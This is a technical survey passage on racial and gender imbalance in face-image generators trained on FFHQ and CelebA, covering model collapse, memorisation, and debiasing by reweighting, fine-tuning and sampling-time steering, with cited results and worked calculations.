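More accurate recognition does not guarantee fairness either. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) uses synthetic data to improve recognition of faces in very small pictures. At every resolution, the false match rate (how often a system takes two different people for the same person) was lowest for white faces and highest for African ones. The models with the best average accuracy had smaller gaps between groups at some resolutions and larger gaps at others. The synthetic data was meant to address low resolution, so there was little reason to expect it to correct a racial imbalance.

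Generated faces are also useful for testing face recognition systems. The 2025 study of low-quality police images, for example, used about 32,000 generated faces labelled white and only 2,200 labelled Black. If a system made an error on one face in a thousand, the test would find about 32 errors among the white faces and 2 among the Black ones, and 2 is too few to give a reliable error rate. Generating more faces would fix this, but it wouldn't help if the generator draws Black people with less variety or detail, because the test would then measure the generator's weaknesses as well as the recognition system's.

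### Training on generated faces

Some generated pictures that spread online end up in the training data of later models. Ho and colleagues warned of this in 2020. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, using StyleGAN2 and FFHQ among other models and datasets. They trained a generator, trained a second one on its output, and repeated this for several generations.

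When each generator learned only from generated faces, the pictures got worse from one generation to the next, and faint grid-like flaws became obvious. Keeping the original photographs in the training set only delayed the decline, but adding enough new real photographs in every generation prevented it.

People usually share their best pictures, so the team also tried selecting for quality at each step, with methods such as truncation. This preserved quality, but variety disappeared faster. In the simplified model of truncation used earlier for GANs, suppose that every generation copies its training data perfectly and then truncates its output at ψ = 0.75. A group that starts at 4% would fall to 1% in the first generation, 0.09% in the second and 0.002% in the third. Each picture would look fine, but 70,000 faces from the third generation would include only one or two from that group.

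Without truncation, the result depends on whether the generator has a consistent bias. In a dataset of 70,000 faces, chance alone typically moves a group's 4% share by less than 0.1 percentage points per generation. But if every generation cut the odds of a Black face by 30%, as one of Perera and Patel's diffusion models did, Black faces would fall from 4% to 0.7% of the dataset after five generations. Nobody seems to have run that experiment on FFHQ and counted the faces by race.

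*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) is the closest study to this question. It examines chains of generators and classifiers in which each model is trained on the output of earlier ones, using datasets that include CelebA. Over the generations, accuracy and fairness declined and minority groups became rarer, in some cases even when the original data were balanced. Balancing a dataset therefore does not reliably prevent bias in later models that are trained on data generated from it.

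These experiments mostly describe a worst case, because new photographs keep appearing online alongside the generated ones and developers can filter their data. FFHQ and CelebA-HQ are fixed collections that were made before generated faces became common. The risk is greater for datasets gathered from the internet today, and for people who enlarge a small dataset with generated pictures.

### Can a generator reproduce a real person's face?

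A face from an FFHQ generator does not normally show a real person. But Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Person (Probably) Exists* that some GAN faces closely resemble people in the training data. The person can be recognisable even when the picture is not a copy of any one photograph, for example because the pose or lighting is new.

In *When Do GANs Replicate?* (2021), Feng, Guo and colleagues trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on subsets of collections including CelebA and LSUN-Bedrooms. The share of generated images that copied training images fell exponentially as the training sets grew. Perera and Patel saw the same tendency in diffusion models.

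Diffusion models seem to pose a greater privacy risk than GANs. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) found them much less private and recovered more than a thousand training images from several models, including photographs of identifiable people. Most of the images recovered from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, had appeared many times in the training data.

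Whether rare groups are more exposed is an open question. FFHQ has only about 2,800 Black faces, and fewer still of subgroups such as old Black women. A generator with few examples of a kind of face has less to blend, so its results may stay closer to particular people. But it learns the general structure of faces from all 70,000 photographs. It also generates rare groups less often, so a random sample is less likely to contain a copy of one of their faces, and truncation lowers that chance further.

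One could test this by generating equal numbers of faces for each group and using a face recognition system to find the training photograph most similar to each face. But these systems confuse African faces with each other more often than white faces, so they would find too many matches for Black people even if the generator copied everyone equally.

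## Changing the data or the training

FFHQ has about 2,800 Black faces, and no change to the training can add more. This limits every attempt to correct a generator's proportions before its training ends. The available methods differ mainly in how much developers need to know about the training images. Some require a label for every face, while others need only a small second collection with the right mix.

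### Balanced subsets and separate generators

The simplest remedy is to discard images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. Balancing Black and other faces in FFHQ this way would keep all 2,800 Black faces and a random 2,800 of the rest, together 8% of the collection. When trained on balanced sets, GANs have reproduced the proportions well, but some diffusion models have still produced unbalanced output.

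Discarding images at random doesn't correct other imbalances, and correcting several at once leaves few images. Only 3.4% of FFHQ's faces are over 60. If age and race were unrelated, about 95 faces would show Black people over 60. A subset with equal numbers in all four combinations (Black or not, over 60 or not) could then contain only about 380 images.

Leyva, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Bias Effects on Face Image Synthesis*, kept all the images, divided them into groups and trained a separate StyleGAN on each. The user can then set each group's share of the output by choosing how many faces to draw from each generator. The researchers formed the groups in two ways. In one, they labelled all 70,000 FFHQ faces by perceived age, gender and race. In the other, a face-recognition network turned each photograph into 512 numbers, and an algorithm reduced these to a two-dimensional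 map on which similar faces lie close together. A statistical model then divided the map into clusters, which the researchers named by looking at the faces.

The version without labels divided FFHQ into eight clusters, including children, Latin males and young Caucasian males, but none for Black faces. Drawing equally from the eight generators would therefore balance the groups that the network could easily separate, and Black faces would appear only as a minority within these clusters.

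The evidence on image quality is mixed. On FFHQ, the combined output of the group generators had an FID of 7.39, compared with 8.04 for a single StyleGAN. On CelebA-HQ, the scores were almost equal (7.81 and 7.79), and three of the four group generators scored worse than the single generator. Scores for individual groups are hard to compare with the single generator's score because the single generator covers a much more varied set of faces.

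In the version with labels, African females were the smallest group and tended to have the worst pictures. Separate training may add to this problem, since a generator trained on only one group can't learn the general structure of faces from the others. But the number of images is not the only factor. For ages 10 to 42, Caucasian and Latin females had nearly the same FID, although Caucasian females had almost 50% more training images.

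### Weighting the training images

Choi and colleagues also keep every image but give some more weight than others. Their method needs a small reference set that already has the desired mix, but no labels during training.

They first train a classifier to tell whether an image comes from the reference set or from the large, biased one. Suppose that half the reference faces are Black, compared with 4% in the biased set, and that the classifier sees equally many images from each set. If race is the only difference, the ideal classifier gives a Black face a 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.04) = 93% chance of coming from the reference set. For any other face, the chance is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.96) = 34%. If c(x) is this probability for image x, the weight of the image is the odds:

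w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

This gives a weight of 12.5 for Black faces and 0.52 for the others. Each weight equals the group's desired share divided by its actual share. Training then multiplies the loss for each biased image by its weight, while reference images keep a weight of 1.

The cost is that training now depends heavily on a few images. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

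effective size = (Σw)² / Σw²

For FFHQ's 70,000 faces, it is

70,000 / (0.04 × 12.5² + 0.96 × 0.52²) ≈ 10,750

An average over the weighted images is thus about as noisy as one over 10,750 equally weighted images. This effective size is nearly twice the 5,600 images in the balanced subset, but both sets contain the same 2,800 Black faces. Adding photographs of people who are not Black would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would raise the effective size only to 11,200.

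Milder weights are a possible compromise, and Choi and colleagues tried raising the weights to different powers. Taking the square root would give Black faces about 17% of the total weight instead of 50%, but the effective size of the dataset would be about 48,700 images.

The method was tested on deliberately skewed versions of CelebA. When 90% of the biased set were women, weighting reduced the fairness discrepancy (FD) by an average of 49% compared with unweighted training on both the biased and reference sets. With 80% women, the reduction was 24%. The pictures were slightly worse. Training on the reference set alone failed to produce recognisable faces.

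In principle, weighting can correct attributes that nobody has labelled, because the classifier responds to any difference between the two sets. But this also means that if the reference set consisted of studio portraits, the weights would favour studio portraits in the biased set. Choi and colleagues took both sets from CelebA, so their tests avoid this problem. They acknowledge that when weighting enlarges a group, its faces vary less in other respects, because the generator learns them from few examples.

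### Weights that depend on the noise level

*Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* applied this method to diffusion models and found that the classifier was overconfident. In one FFHQ experiment with 5,000 reference faces, more than 75% of the biased images received a weight below 0.01, so the model learned almost nothing from them.

The paper's solution uses the noise that diffusion training already adds. The classifier has to tell which set each noisy image came from. With little noise it is still overconfident, but heavy noise makes the two sets look alike, so the weights approach 1. The model can therefore still learn at higher noise levels from a photograph whose weight is near zero at low noise.

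The method also changes the network's training target, because these weights are not enough by themselves. A weight that depends only on the noisy image applies equally to all the photographs that could have produced it, so it does not change the average that the network learns to estimate.

The paper expresses this answer as a score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. The score is the noise estimate with its sign reversed and its scale adjusted. If s is the network's score for the noisy image xₜ and wₜ is the weight at noise level t, the new loss is

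wₜ(xₜ) · ‖s(xₜ, t) − usual target − ∇ log wₜ(xₜ)‖²

The added term, ∇ log wₜ, points towards images that are relatively more common in the reference set. With an ideal classifier, the network does best when it reproduces the reference distribution. A test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects and animals, confirmed that this term accounts for most of the improvement. The weights alone raised FID from 12.99 to 13.27, the added term alone lowered it to 11.62, and both together lowered it to 11.51.

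For the FFHQ tests, the researchers selected 40,000 faces so that 80% or 90% were women. They compared the results with a balanced set of 50,000 faces, using FID:

| Training method | 80% women, 500 reference faces | 80% women, 5,000 reference faces | 90% women, 500 reference faces | 90% women, 5,000 reference faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.29 | 4.88 | 8.59 | 5.75 |
| Fixed weights | 11.30 | 5.50 | 11.68 | 5.60 |
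| Noise-dependent method | 7.10 | 4.49 | 8.06 | 4.83 |

Fixed weights did worse than no correction in three of the four tests. The noise-dependent method was best in all four, but with 500 reference faces its advantage over no correction was small. FID alone doesn't measure how far the share of women moved.

The CelebA test did include counts. It used the collection's existing imbalance in gender and hair colour, with a balanced reference set of 8,140 faces:

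| | Women, other hair | Men, other hair | Women, black hair | Men, black hair | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 46.5% | 29.6% | 11.5% | 12.4% | – |
| No correction | 42.8% | 30.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 3.55 |
| Fixed weights | 34.6% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 2.43 |
| Noise-dependent method | 31.0% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 2.40 |
| Reference set only | 28.0% | 29.8% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 2.82 |

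The noise-dependent method reduced FD, measured against equal shares, from 0.245 to 0.091. It brought the share of women to 51%, but the share of faces with black hair to only 41%. The model trained only on the balanced reference set reached 42% black hair, so part of the remaining gap may come from the classifier that counted hair colours.

That last model came slightly closer to equal shares than any other, with an FD of 0.083. So adding the 163,000 biased faces to the 8,000 balanced ones mainly improved the quality of the pictures. Weighting is more useful when the reference set is too small to train a good generator, but the classifier is also less reliable in that case.

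### Fine-tuning a trained generator

*Fair Generative Models via Transfer Learning* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) presents fairTL, which continues training an existing generator on a small balanced dataset instead of reweighting the training examples. It can therefore correct a generator that someone else has released, even if the original training data are unavailable.

The generator can forget much of what it learned and produce only a narrow range of faces. An improved version, fairTL++, has two safeguards against this. It initially freezes the first two layers of the discriminator, which have little to do with the attribute, and lets them change later. It also keeps an unaltered copy of the old discriminator, which provides 40% of the feedback on generated images, with the other 60% coming from the new one.

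Teo and colleagues compared their methods with Choi and colleagues' weighting on a CelebA set with 90% women. The size of the reference set is relative to the biased one:

| Reference set | Measure | Weighting | fairTL | fairTL++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | FD | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.010 |
| 25% | FID | 19.2 | 14.2 | 9.0 |
| 2.5% | FD | 0.246 | 0.130 | 0.092 |
| 2.5% | FID | 25.8 | 23.6 | 20.7 |

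With the smaller reference set, weighting left a split of about 67/33, while fairTL++ reached about 57/43, a clear improvement. However, the difference between 0.090 and 0.087 means little, and the 0.010 is less precise than it looks, because all these figures come from a ResNet-18. That type of classifier underestimated FD by 0.045 in the CLEAM test.

They also fine-tuned a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, using reference sets of about 1,750 faces, 2.5% the size of the original data. With fairTL++, FD fell from 0.102 to 0.067 for gender, from 0.277 to 0.056 for "young" and from 0.376 to 0.025 for moustaches. But each attribute had its own reference set and generator, so no generator was balanced on all of them.

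When the gender of a generated face changed, its perceived race stayed the same, so fine-tuning for gender probably leaves FFHQ's racial skew in place. Teo and colleagues did balance race in a separate test on UTKFace, another face collection, starting from a set that was 90% white. With a reference set a tenth of that size, their method had an FD of 0.003, compared with 0.205 for weighting. The test used only two categories, white and non-white, so it does not show which groups made up the non-white half.

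Balancing one attribute can unbalance another. The original FD for moustaches corresponds to moustaches on about 23% of faces. About 55% of FFHQ's faces are women, so if no woman has a moustache, women make up 72% of the faces without one. In a reference set where half the faces have moustaches, the share of women would fall to 36%, unless the selection also accounted for gender.

A small reference set also has few distinct faces, with only 875 in each half of a balanced set of 1,750. The lower FIDs of fairTL++ suggest that it keeps more variety than fairTL, but they don't measure variety within each group. The published results also don't include a check for copied training faces, which are more common with small training sets, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning exposes the people in the reference set.

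### New faces, collected with consent

More photographs of under-represented people would address the shortage directly. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, Sony AI's collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, who gave informed consent, were paid and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. This avoids FFHQ's main consent problem, and people who change their minds can have their pictures removed. Sony AI then issues a new version and tells users to delete the old one, but this does not affect models they have already built.

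FHIBE is far too small to replace FFHQ. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that the images cost about $308,500, or $30 each. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000, not counting the work of 25 staff. At the same price per image, matching FFHQ's 70,000 photographs would cost about $2.1 million before fixed costs. A large company could afford that, but most academic groups could not.

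The planned balance was also hard to achieve. Sony AI aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, or about 40 people in each, but younger people and those of African or Asian ancestry are over-represented and older people are under-represented. Participants had to pass an English test, and residents of mainland China and four US states could not take part.

FHIBE's terms of use allow users to evaluate models with the dataset but not to train them, except to develop methods that detect or reduce bias. Sony AI's *Data card* confirms that this exception covers commercial as well as research use. Training a new face generator on FHIBE would break the terms. Training a classifier to calculate weights for FFHQ seems to fall within the exception. Fine-tuning an existing generator, as in fairTL, is borderline because it reduces bias but also trains a generator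 on the participants' faces.

Even where the terms allow it, FHIBE would be a problematic reference set for FFHQ. FHIBE contains only adults, so an ideal classifier would give every child in FFHQ a weight of zero. Sony AI also rejected photographs with deliberately blurred backgrounds, so the weights would favour FFHQ pictures with sharp backgrounds, regardless of who was in them. FHIBE is better suited to testing. Hutiri and Hoag list face super-resolution, the task PULSE performs, among the uses Sony AI has validated FHIBE for.

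## Correcting the proportions when images are sampled

The user of a trained generator controls its random inputs and, with a diffusion model, every step from noise to image. The user can therefore change the proportions of groups in the output without retraining the generator, and can choose a new target for each run. This also works on generators that someone else trained and released, provided they can already produce images of every group.

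### Choosing a GAN's inputs

The crudest method is to generate more faces than needed and discard the surplus. A GAN trained on FFHQ makes about 4% Black faces, so 12,500 random vectors should yield about 500. Each face takes only one pass through the network, so the discarded faces waste little compute.

In *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020), Tan, Shen and Zhou presented a less wasteful method, which changes the latent vectors themselves so that the generated faces are balanced. One way to do this is to shift vectors along an attribute direction, such as the one for eyeglasses, until the groups are equal in size, and then draw new vectors from the region the balanced set occupies. In *Balancing Act* (2024), Parihar, Bhat and colleagues note that such control is easier in GANs because their latent spaces separate attributes comparatively well. The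 separation is still far from perfect, and adding glasses this way may also make a face look older.

MaGNET (2022) doesn't use attributes at all. It treats the possible outputs of a generator as a surface and tries to sample that surface evenly. A generator squeezes some regions of latent space into a small patch of very similar images and stretches others over a large patch of varied ones. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the latent vector z, the stretching factor at z is

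√det(JᵀJ)

If one starts with vectors spread evenly over the latent space and picks among them in proportion to this factor, the chance of sampling any patch of the surface is proportional to its area. Rare kinds of image then come up more often.

Sampling the surface evenly does not make the groups equal, though. If Black faces cover a tenth of the surface, they will make up a tenth of the output. Parihar and colleagues tested MaGNET on a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, and it made little difference. The fairness discrepancy (FD) fell from 0.307 to 0.267 for gender and from 0.463 to 0.454 for race, and rose slightly for eyeglasses. The change for gender corresponds to a shift from about a 72/28 split to 69/31.

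### Why the target applies to a batch

Discarding surplus images wastes much more computation with a diffusion model, which needs dozens or hundreds of passes per image. It makes more sense to steer each image while it forms, but then someone has to decide which attribute to steer each one toward. A target such as half women and half men applies to the whole set of faces, so any one face is acceptable if the others balance it.

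The obvious method, tossing a coin for each image and using classifier guidance to turn it into a man or a woman accordingly, works badly. Parihar and colleagues showed why by taking faces that were turning into women, sorting them into four groups by their distance from a gender classifier's boundary, and steering them all towards men. The two groups nearest the boundary changed easily, but the two furthest away came out distorted. Guidance becomes effective only after some of the noise has cleared, and by then some faces already have strongly feminine features. A coin toss forces many of those faces to change while leaving alone others that would change more easily.

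The mathematics of diffusion also shows why timing matters. At each step, the sampler follows the score, the direction in which the noisy image x becomes more probable. The score is a weighted average over groups a:

∇ log p(x) = Σₐ P(a | x) · ∇ log p(x | a)

Each group pulls the image x towards itself, with a weight equal to the probability that x will end up in that group. The weights start at the groups' shares of the training data, but as the face takes shape, one weight approaches 1 and the rest approach 0. *Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance* (Tiwary, Verma and Prathosh, 2026) gives a version of this formula with the weights fixed at the groups' overall shares. This version is exact only at the start of sampling.

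A small adjustment at the right moment can therefore make changes that a large one can't make later. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) observed this in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, where they adjusted a text-to-image model's internal representation of the prompt during sampling. Early adjustments changed the person as a whole, while late ones mostly altered local details. An unconditional generator has no prompt, so the adjustment has to act on the image or on the network's activations.

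### Reading attributes inside the network

*Balancing Act* works on the activations of a diffusion network's middle layer. The network compresses the noisy image through a series of layers down to this narrow layer, then expands it again. The middle layer's activations, h, contain a lot of information about the face even while the image still looks like noise.

For each attribute, Parihar and colleagues selected 2,000 CelebA-HQ photographs, half with the attribute and half without. They used existing labels for eyeglasses, and for gender and race they used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a sentence. They ran the diffusion sampler backwards on each photograph, recorded h at every step, and trained a linear classifier for each step. This took about eight minutes per attribute on one graphics card. Even with 500 examples, the gender classifier was over 90% accurate at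 most steps.

During sampling, the method processes about 100 images together. At each step it averages the classifier's probabilities over the batch to get p̂, measures the distance L between p̂ and the target, and adjusts the activations of every image i to reduce it:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ − γ · ∂L(p̂, target) / ∂hᵢ

where γ sets the strength. Nobody assigns a face to a group, but the formula picks out the easy cases by itself. With two groups, the size of the adjustment is proportional to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that face i is a man. This is 0.25 for a face at 50%, 0.05 for one at 95% and 0.01 for one at 99%. Undecided faces thus move most, and clear ones hardly move. In principle, a batch of androgynous faces, each rated 50% male, would also meet the target, but such faces are rare in the training data, so the diffusion model itself works against this.

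The batch target worked better than presetting groups by coin toss on all three attributes tested. For race, FD was 0.113 with the batch target, 0.184 with preset groups and 0.334 without correction. Very small batches worked less well. For gender, FD was 0.108 with two images per batch, 0.062 with ten and 0.046 with a hundred. In a fair random sample, two faces have the same gender half the time, so a method that forces every pair towards one man and one woman makes unnecessary changes.

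The target proportions need not be equal. When Parihar and colleagues asked for 90% Black and 10% white faces, they got about 67% and 33%, well short of the target but far from the original mix. They also used the method to improve a race classifier trained on 10,000 white faces and 1,000 Black ones. Adding 9,000 generated Black faces raised its accuracy from 76% to 91% for Black women and from 70% to 91% for Black men, while accuracy for white people fell by about two points.

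### Sampling as a control problem

Luan and colleagues let the sampler finish a whole batch before they check the result, so they don't need to read unfinished images. They then work out how small adjustments during sampling would have improved the batch. Engineers use similar mathematics to plan a rocket's path, where a small early correction can avoid a large one later.

If uₜ is the push at time t, the method looks for the pushes that minimise

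D(p̂ ‖ target) + (ρ/2) ∫ ‖uₜ‖² dt

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the finished batch's proportions p̂ are from the target. The second penalises strong pushes, so that the images stay close to what the model would have produced without them. In each round, the sampler turns the batch's starting noise into finished faces, a classifier rates them, and a calculation that runs backwards through all the steps updates the pushes. After about ten rounds from the same starting noise, the sampler produces the final batch.

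They tested this on a diffusion model trained on FFHQ, with equal shares as the target:

| Groups to equalise | FD before | FD after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three age groups | 0.25 | 0.028 | 50.7 | 48.6 |
| Two genders | 0.052 | 0.009 | 50.7 | 48.4 |
| Four race groups | 0.65 | 0.038 | 50.7 | 45.6 |
| All 24 combinations | 0.308 | 0.061 | 46.3 | 41.3 |

The last row has the most demanding target. Before correction, 57% of the faces would have had to change group to reach it, and after correction 11% would. For comparison, Luan and colleagues tried a method that guides the batch by classifying rough estimates of the finished faces midway through sampling. It reduced the race FD only to 0.45, and FID doubled to 104.

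These FDs probably overstate how well the method works, because the same classifier steers the faces and scores them. The penalty on strong pushes makes this worse, since it favours the smallest change that produces the desired classification, which a person might not notice. FID improved in every row, so the pictures did not obviously deteriorate, but confirming the new proportions would require a second classifier or human raters. The test was also small, with 960 to 1,080 images per result.

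The method is also slow. Going backwards through a step takes two to three times as long as going forwards, so with ten rounds each image takes roughly 30 to 40 times as long as with plain sampling. Luan and colleagues accept this because the method avoids retraining the model. That is reasonable for a few thousand images, but for millions, fine-tuning would probably take less time overall.

### Assigning each face to a group

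Score Guidance, the method of Tiwary and colleagues, returns to explicit groups but chooses the members sensibly. The user supplies eight example photographs per group. The method runs the sampler backwards on them and averages the results, which gives each group a typical face, e, for every noise level. Early in sampling, it compares each new image with these averages. If the target is half men, it tags the half of the batch closest to the average man as men and the rest as women. Then it pulls the current estimate x̂ of each finished face to a fixed distance r from its group's average:

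x̂′ = e + r · (x̂ − e) / ‖x̂ − e‖

A small r makes group membership more certain but the faces more alike. The method needs no trained classifier. It was less accurate when it used sentences instead of example photographs, with a race FD of 0.093 rather than 0.024.

*Debias Anything*, released in October 2026, makes the sentences work better. d'Audiffret and colleagues start from SigLIP 2, a newer relative of CLIP that turns pictures and sentences into vectors in a shared space. SigLIP 2 can't interpret noisy images, so they train a small network, the adapter, to predict the finished picture's vector from the diffusion model's middle-layer activations. Training it for the CelebA-HQ model took about four hours and used 28,000 photographs and no labels. The same adapter works for any attribute.

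To balance gender, the user writes "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". The difference between the two sentence vectors gives a direction, and a face's score is how far its predicted vector points that way. Suppose a batch of four half-formed faces has these invented scores, where a positive score means closer to "woman", and the target is two women and two men:

| Face | Score | If left alone | Assigned to |
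|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | Woman | Women |
| B | +0.20 | Woman | Women |
| C | +0.05 | Woman | Men |
| D | −0.15 | Man | Men |

The method picks the assignment with the highest total, adding a face's score if the face is assigned to the women and subtracting it if the face is assigned to the men. Here the total is 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.60. Assigning B to the men instead of C would give 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.30. With two groups, ranking the faces by score and splitting the list at the target share always gives the best assignment.

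Only C has to change, and it was close to the boundary between the two groups. Choosing two women and two men at random would change two faces on average, and half the time it would turn A, the clearest woman, into a man. The sampler pushes each face towards its assigned group and recalculates the assignment at every step. *Balancing Act* would push all four faces towards "man", though it would push A only weakly.

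For an attribute with more groups, the method compares each group's sentence with a neutral one, such as "a photo of a person", and a standard matching algorithm fills all the quotas at once. The user can also name attributes that CelebA-HQ doesn't label, such as red hair.

The adapter helps most with rare attributes. In a test on CelebA, the FD for eyeglasses was 0.614 without steering. At the same strength, steering with the adapter reduced it to 0.320, while applying SigLIP 2 to the blurry midway estimate reduced it to 0.573. For gender, the two approaches performed about equally well.

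### The comparison on CelebA-HQ

d'Audiffret and colleagues ran three of these methods on the same diffusion model, trained on CelebA-HQ. For each attribute they generated 10,000 images per method. These are the results for race, where the classifier could answer only "white" or "Black":

| Method | Race FD | Larger group's share | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.606 | 93% | 62.8 |
| Balancing Act | 0.182 | 63% | 52.0 |
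| Score Guidance | 0.012 | 51% | 65.4 |
| Debias Anything | 0.008 | 51% | 58.2 |

All three methods removed most of the imbalance, and two of them removed nearly all of it. The difference between 0.012 and 0.008 does not matter in practice, because it amounts to 0.3 percentage points and the race classifier's errors are probably larger. Those errors could not be corrected without labels.

The FIDs are harder to interpret because the reference set is balanced by race, so the scores reflect both proportions and quality. With weaker steering, *Debias Anything* had an FD of 0.159 and an FID of 54.2, close to *Balancing Act* on both measures. Stronger steering improved the proportions but raised the FID to 58.2, so the faces must have become less like the reference photographs in other ways, evidently by losing some quality or variety.

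Every row comes from *Debias Anything*'s own runs, which used a single random seed. *Debias Anything* tuned its method's strength separately for each attribute but used Score Guidance's gender settings throughout, which may have put Score Guidance at a disadvantage on race. Tiwary and colleagues had reported a much better race FID of 39.8 for their own method, and d'Audiffret and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the reference photographs differed. No independent comparison seems to exist yet.

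Counting methods also differ, so these FDs are not comparable with those in *Balancing Act*, which averages a classifier's probabilities. *Balancing Act* gives an eyeglasses FD of 0.251 for the same uncorrected model, which would mean that about a third of its faces wear glasses. The count by d'Audiffret and colleagues, based on labels and corrected with CLEAM, gives 0.666, or about 3% with glasses. This is far more plausible, because only 1,468 of the 30,000 photographs in CelebA-HQ (5%) show glasses.

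### Lost variety and shifted attributes

Steering tends to make faces more alike. In one example from *Debias Anything*, six faces had different poses before correction, and all looked straight at the camera afterwards. *What does guidance do?* (2024) finds the same tendency in a setting simple enough to analyse exactly. As guidance gets stronger, the variety of the samples shrinks towards zero, and the samples don't follow the distribution that guidance is supposed to produce.

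d'Audiffret and colleagues respond with a second push, towards unusual images. They add noise to the current estimate of a face, remove it again, and check how far the predicted vector has moved. A typical face barely moves because the model restores it easily, while an unusual one drifts towards the typical. The sampler then favours faces that would drift. On CelebA, this increased a measure of variety for both gender and eyeglasses, although for eyeglasses FID got worse. On CelebA-HQ at full strength it hardly changed FID. Their examples show some turned heads returning, but they did not count poses.

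Balancing one attribute can also unbalance another. When d'Audiffret and colleagues steered CelebA faces towards equal numbers with and without glasses, the gender FD rose from 0.096 to 0.343 at the strongest setting. This means the gender split went from about 57/43 to 74/26, presumably in favour of men, who wear most of the glasses in CelebA. They acknowledge this and recommend setting targets for combinations of attributes.

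Targets that cover several attributes at once help but are harder to reach. Tiwary and colleagues tag every image for two attributes, treat them as unrelated, and alternate between correcting one and the other. Parihar and colleagues tried to equalise all eight combinations of gender, race and glasses, and reduced FD from 0.768 to 0.408. Every added attribute multiplies the number of groups, so the batch has to grow. Luan and colleagues used batches of 72 for their 24 combinations, which leaves three faces for each.

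*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) finds clusters in the model's activations and steers towards equal numbers in each, so nobody has to choose attributes. This could catch skews that nobody thought to name. But the clusters may not match the groups people care about. When Leyva and colleagues divided FFHQ into eight clusters, none was for Black faces.

### Errors the classifier passes on

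A sampler that relies on a classifier also inherits its mistakes, and for a small group these can be serious. In the earlier example of a group that makes up 4% of the output, only 56% of the faces that the classifier gave the group's label really belonged to it. Someone who keeps generating faces until half the collection has that label will end up with only

0.5 × 56% + 0.5 × 0.4% ≈ 28%

real members, where 0.4% is the share of members among the other faces. The same classifier would count a perfect 50%. CLEAM can't repair this, because selecting faces by label changes the error rates that the correction relies on. In this example it would give 54%, which is even further off. Steering differs from selection, since it changes the faces as well as choosing among them, but it can exploit a classifier's errors in the same way.

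The best protection is to score the faces with a model that was not used to steer their generation, as Parihar and colleagues and d'Audiffret and colleagues both did. This doesn't help if the two models share a bias, for example because both were trained on photographs in which most people with short hair are men. d'Audiffret and colleagues concede that their figures are only as accurate as the classifiers, and suggest building the error correction into the sampler so that it targets the true share instead of the share the classifier counts.

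### Groups the model can hardly draw

Steering can't easily produce images of a kind that a model has barely learned. d'Audiffret and colleagues applied *Debias Anything* to Stable Diffusion 1.5, aiming for half of the people in each occupation to be women. The share of women was 51% for doctors and 57% for firefighters, but 71% for nurses and 77% for receptionists. In an earlier test of a nearly identical model, almost every nurse and receptionist was a woman. Such a model already generates some female doctors and firefighters, so the sampler only has to produce more of them, but it generates almost no male nurses.

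Methods that edit the model's internal features directly can reduce bias further. One of them, DiffLens, had an average gender FD of 0.046 over the same four occupations, compared with 0.200 for *Debias Anything*, but DiffLens needs labelled images to locate those features.

A user can sample images of a small group as often as they like, but the model still learned that group from few photographs. For FFHQ, this limit applies more to combinations such as old Black women than to Black faces as a whole.

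In text-to-image models, the strength of ordinary prompt guidance also shifts the proportions. Kim and colleagues measured this effect in FLUX.2. They separate the model's own bias from the bias that guidance adds, and warn that the bias from guidance can persist after the model's own bias has been corrected. d'Audiffret and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion at only one guidance strength, so their correction may not hold at others.

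A website that makes one face per visitor has no batch to balance. It could keep a running count and choose the group of each new face accordingly, but it would then have to force single images into preset groups, which distorted faces in the coin-toss experiment.

### A control that works in both directions

In the four-face example, a quota of zero women would assign all four faces to the male group. This requires no other change to the sampler, and the user doesn't need any labelled data. Someone could use this to remove an ethnic group from a set of supposedly random citizens, or to show only one kind of person in an advertisement.

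d'Audiffret and colleagues, who warn of this risk themselves, answer that people can use any method that controls an attribute this way, including the older ones that need labels. That is true, but theirs makes it easier, because a pair of sentences now replaces a labelled dataset. On the other hand, text-to-image models already let anyone ask for a single group in the prompt, so the added risk is mostly confined to unconditional generators.

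A subtler misuse is to balance the attributes an auditor is likely to check and leave the others skewed. Luan and colleagues warn about this and advise users to validate the classifiers and check the results across relevant subgroups. Balancing one attribute can also skew another by accident, as happened with eyeglasses and gender. An auditor who receives only the finished images can count attributes that nobody steered, but can't tell whether the model or the sampler produced the proportions. The correction is in the sampling code, so anyone with a copy of the model can switch it off.
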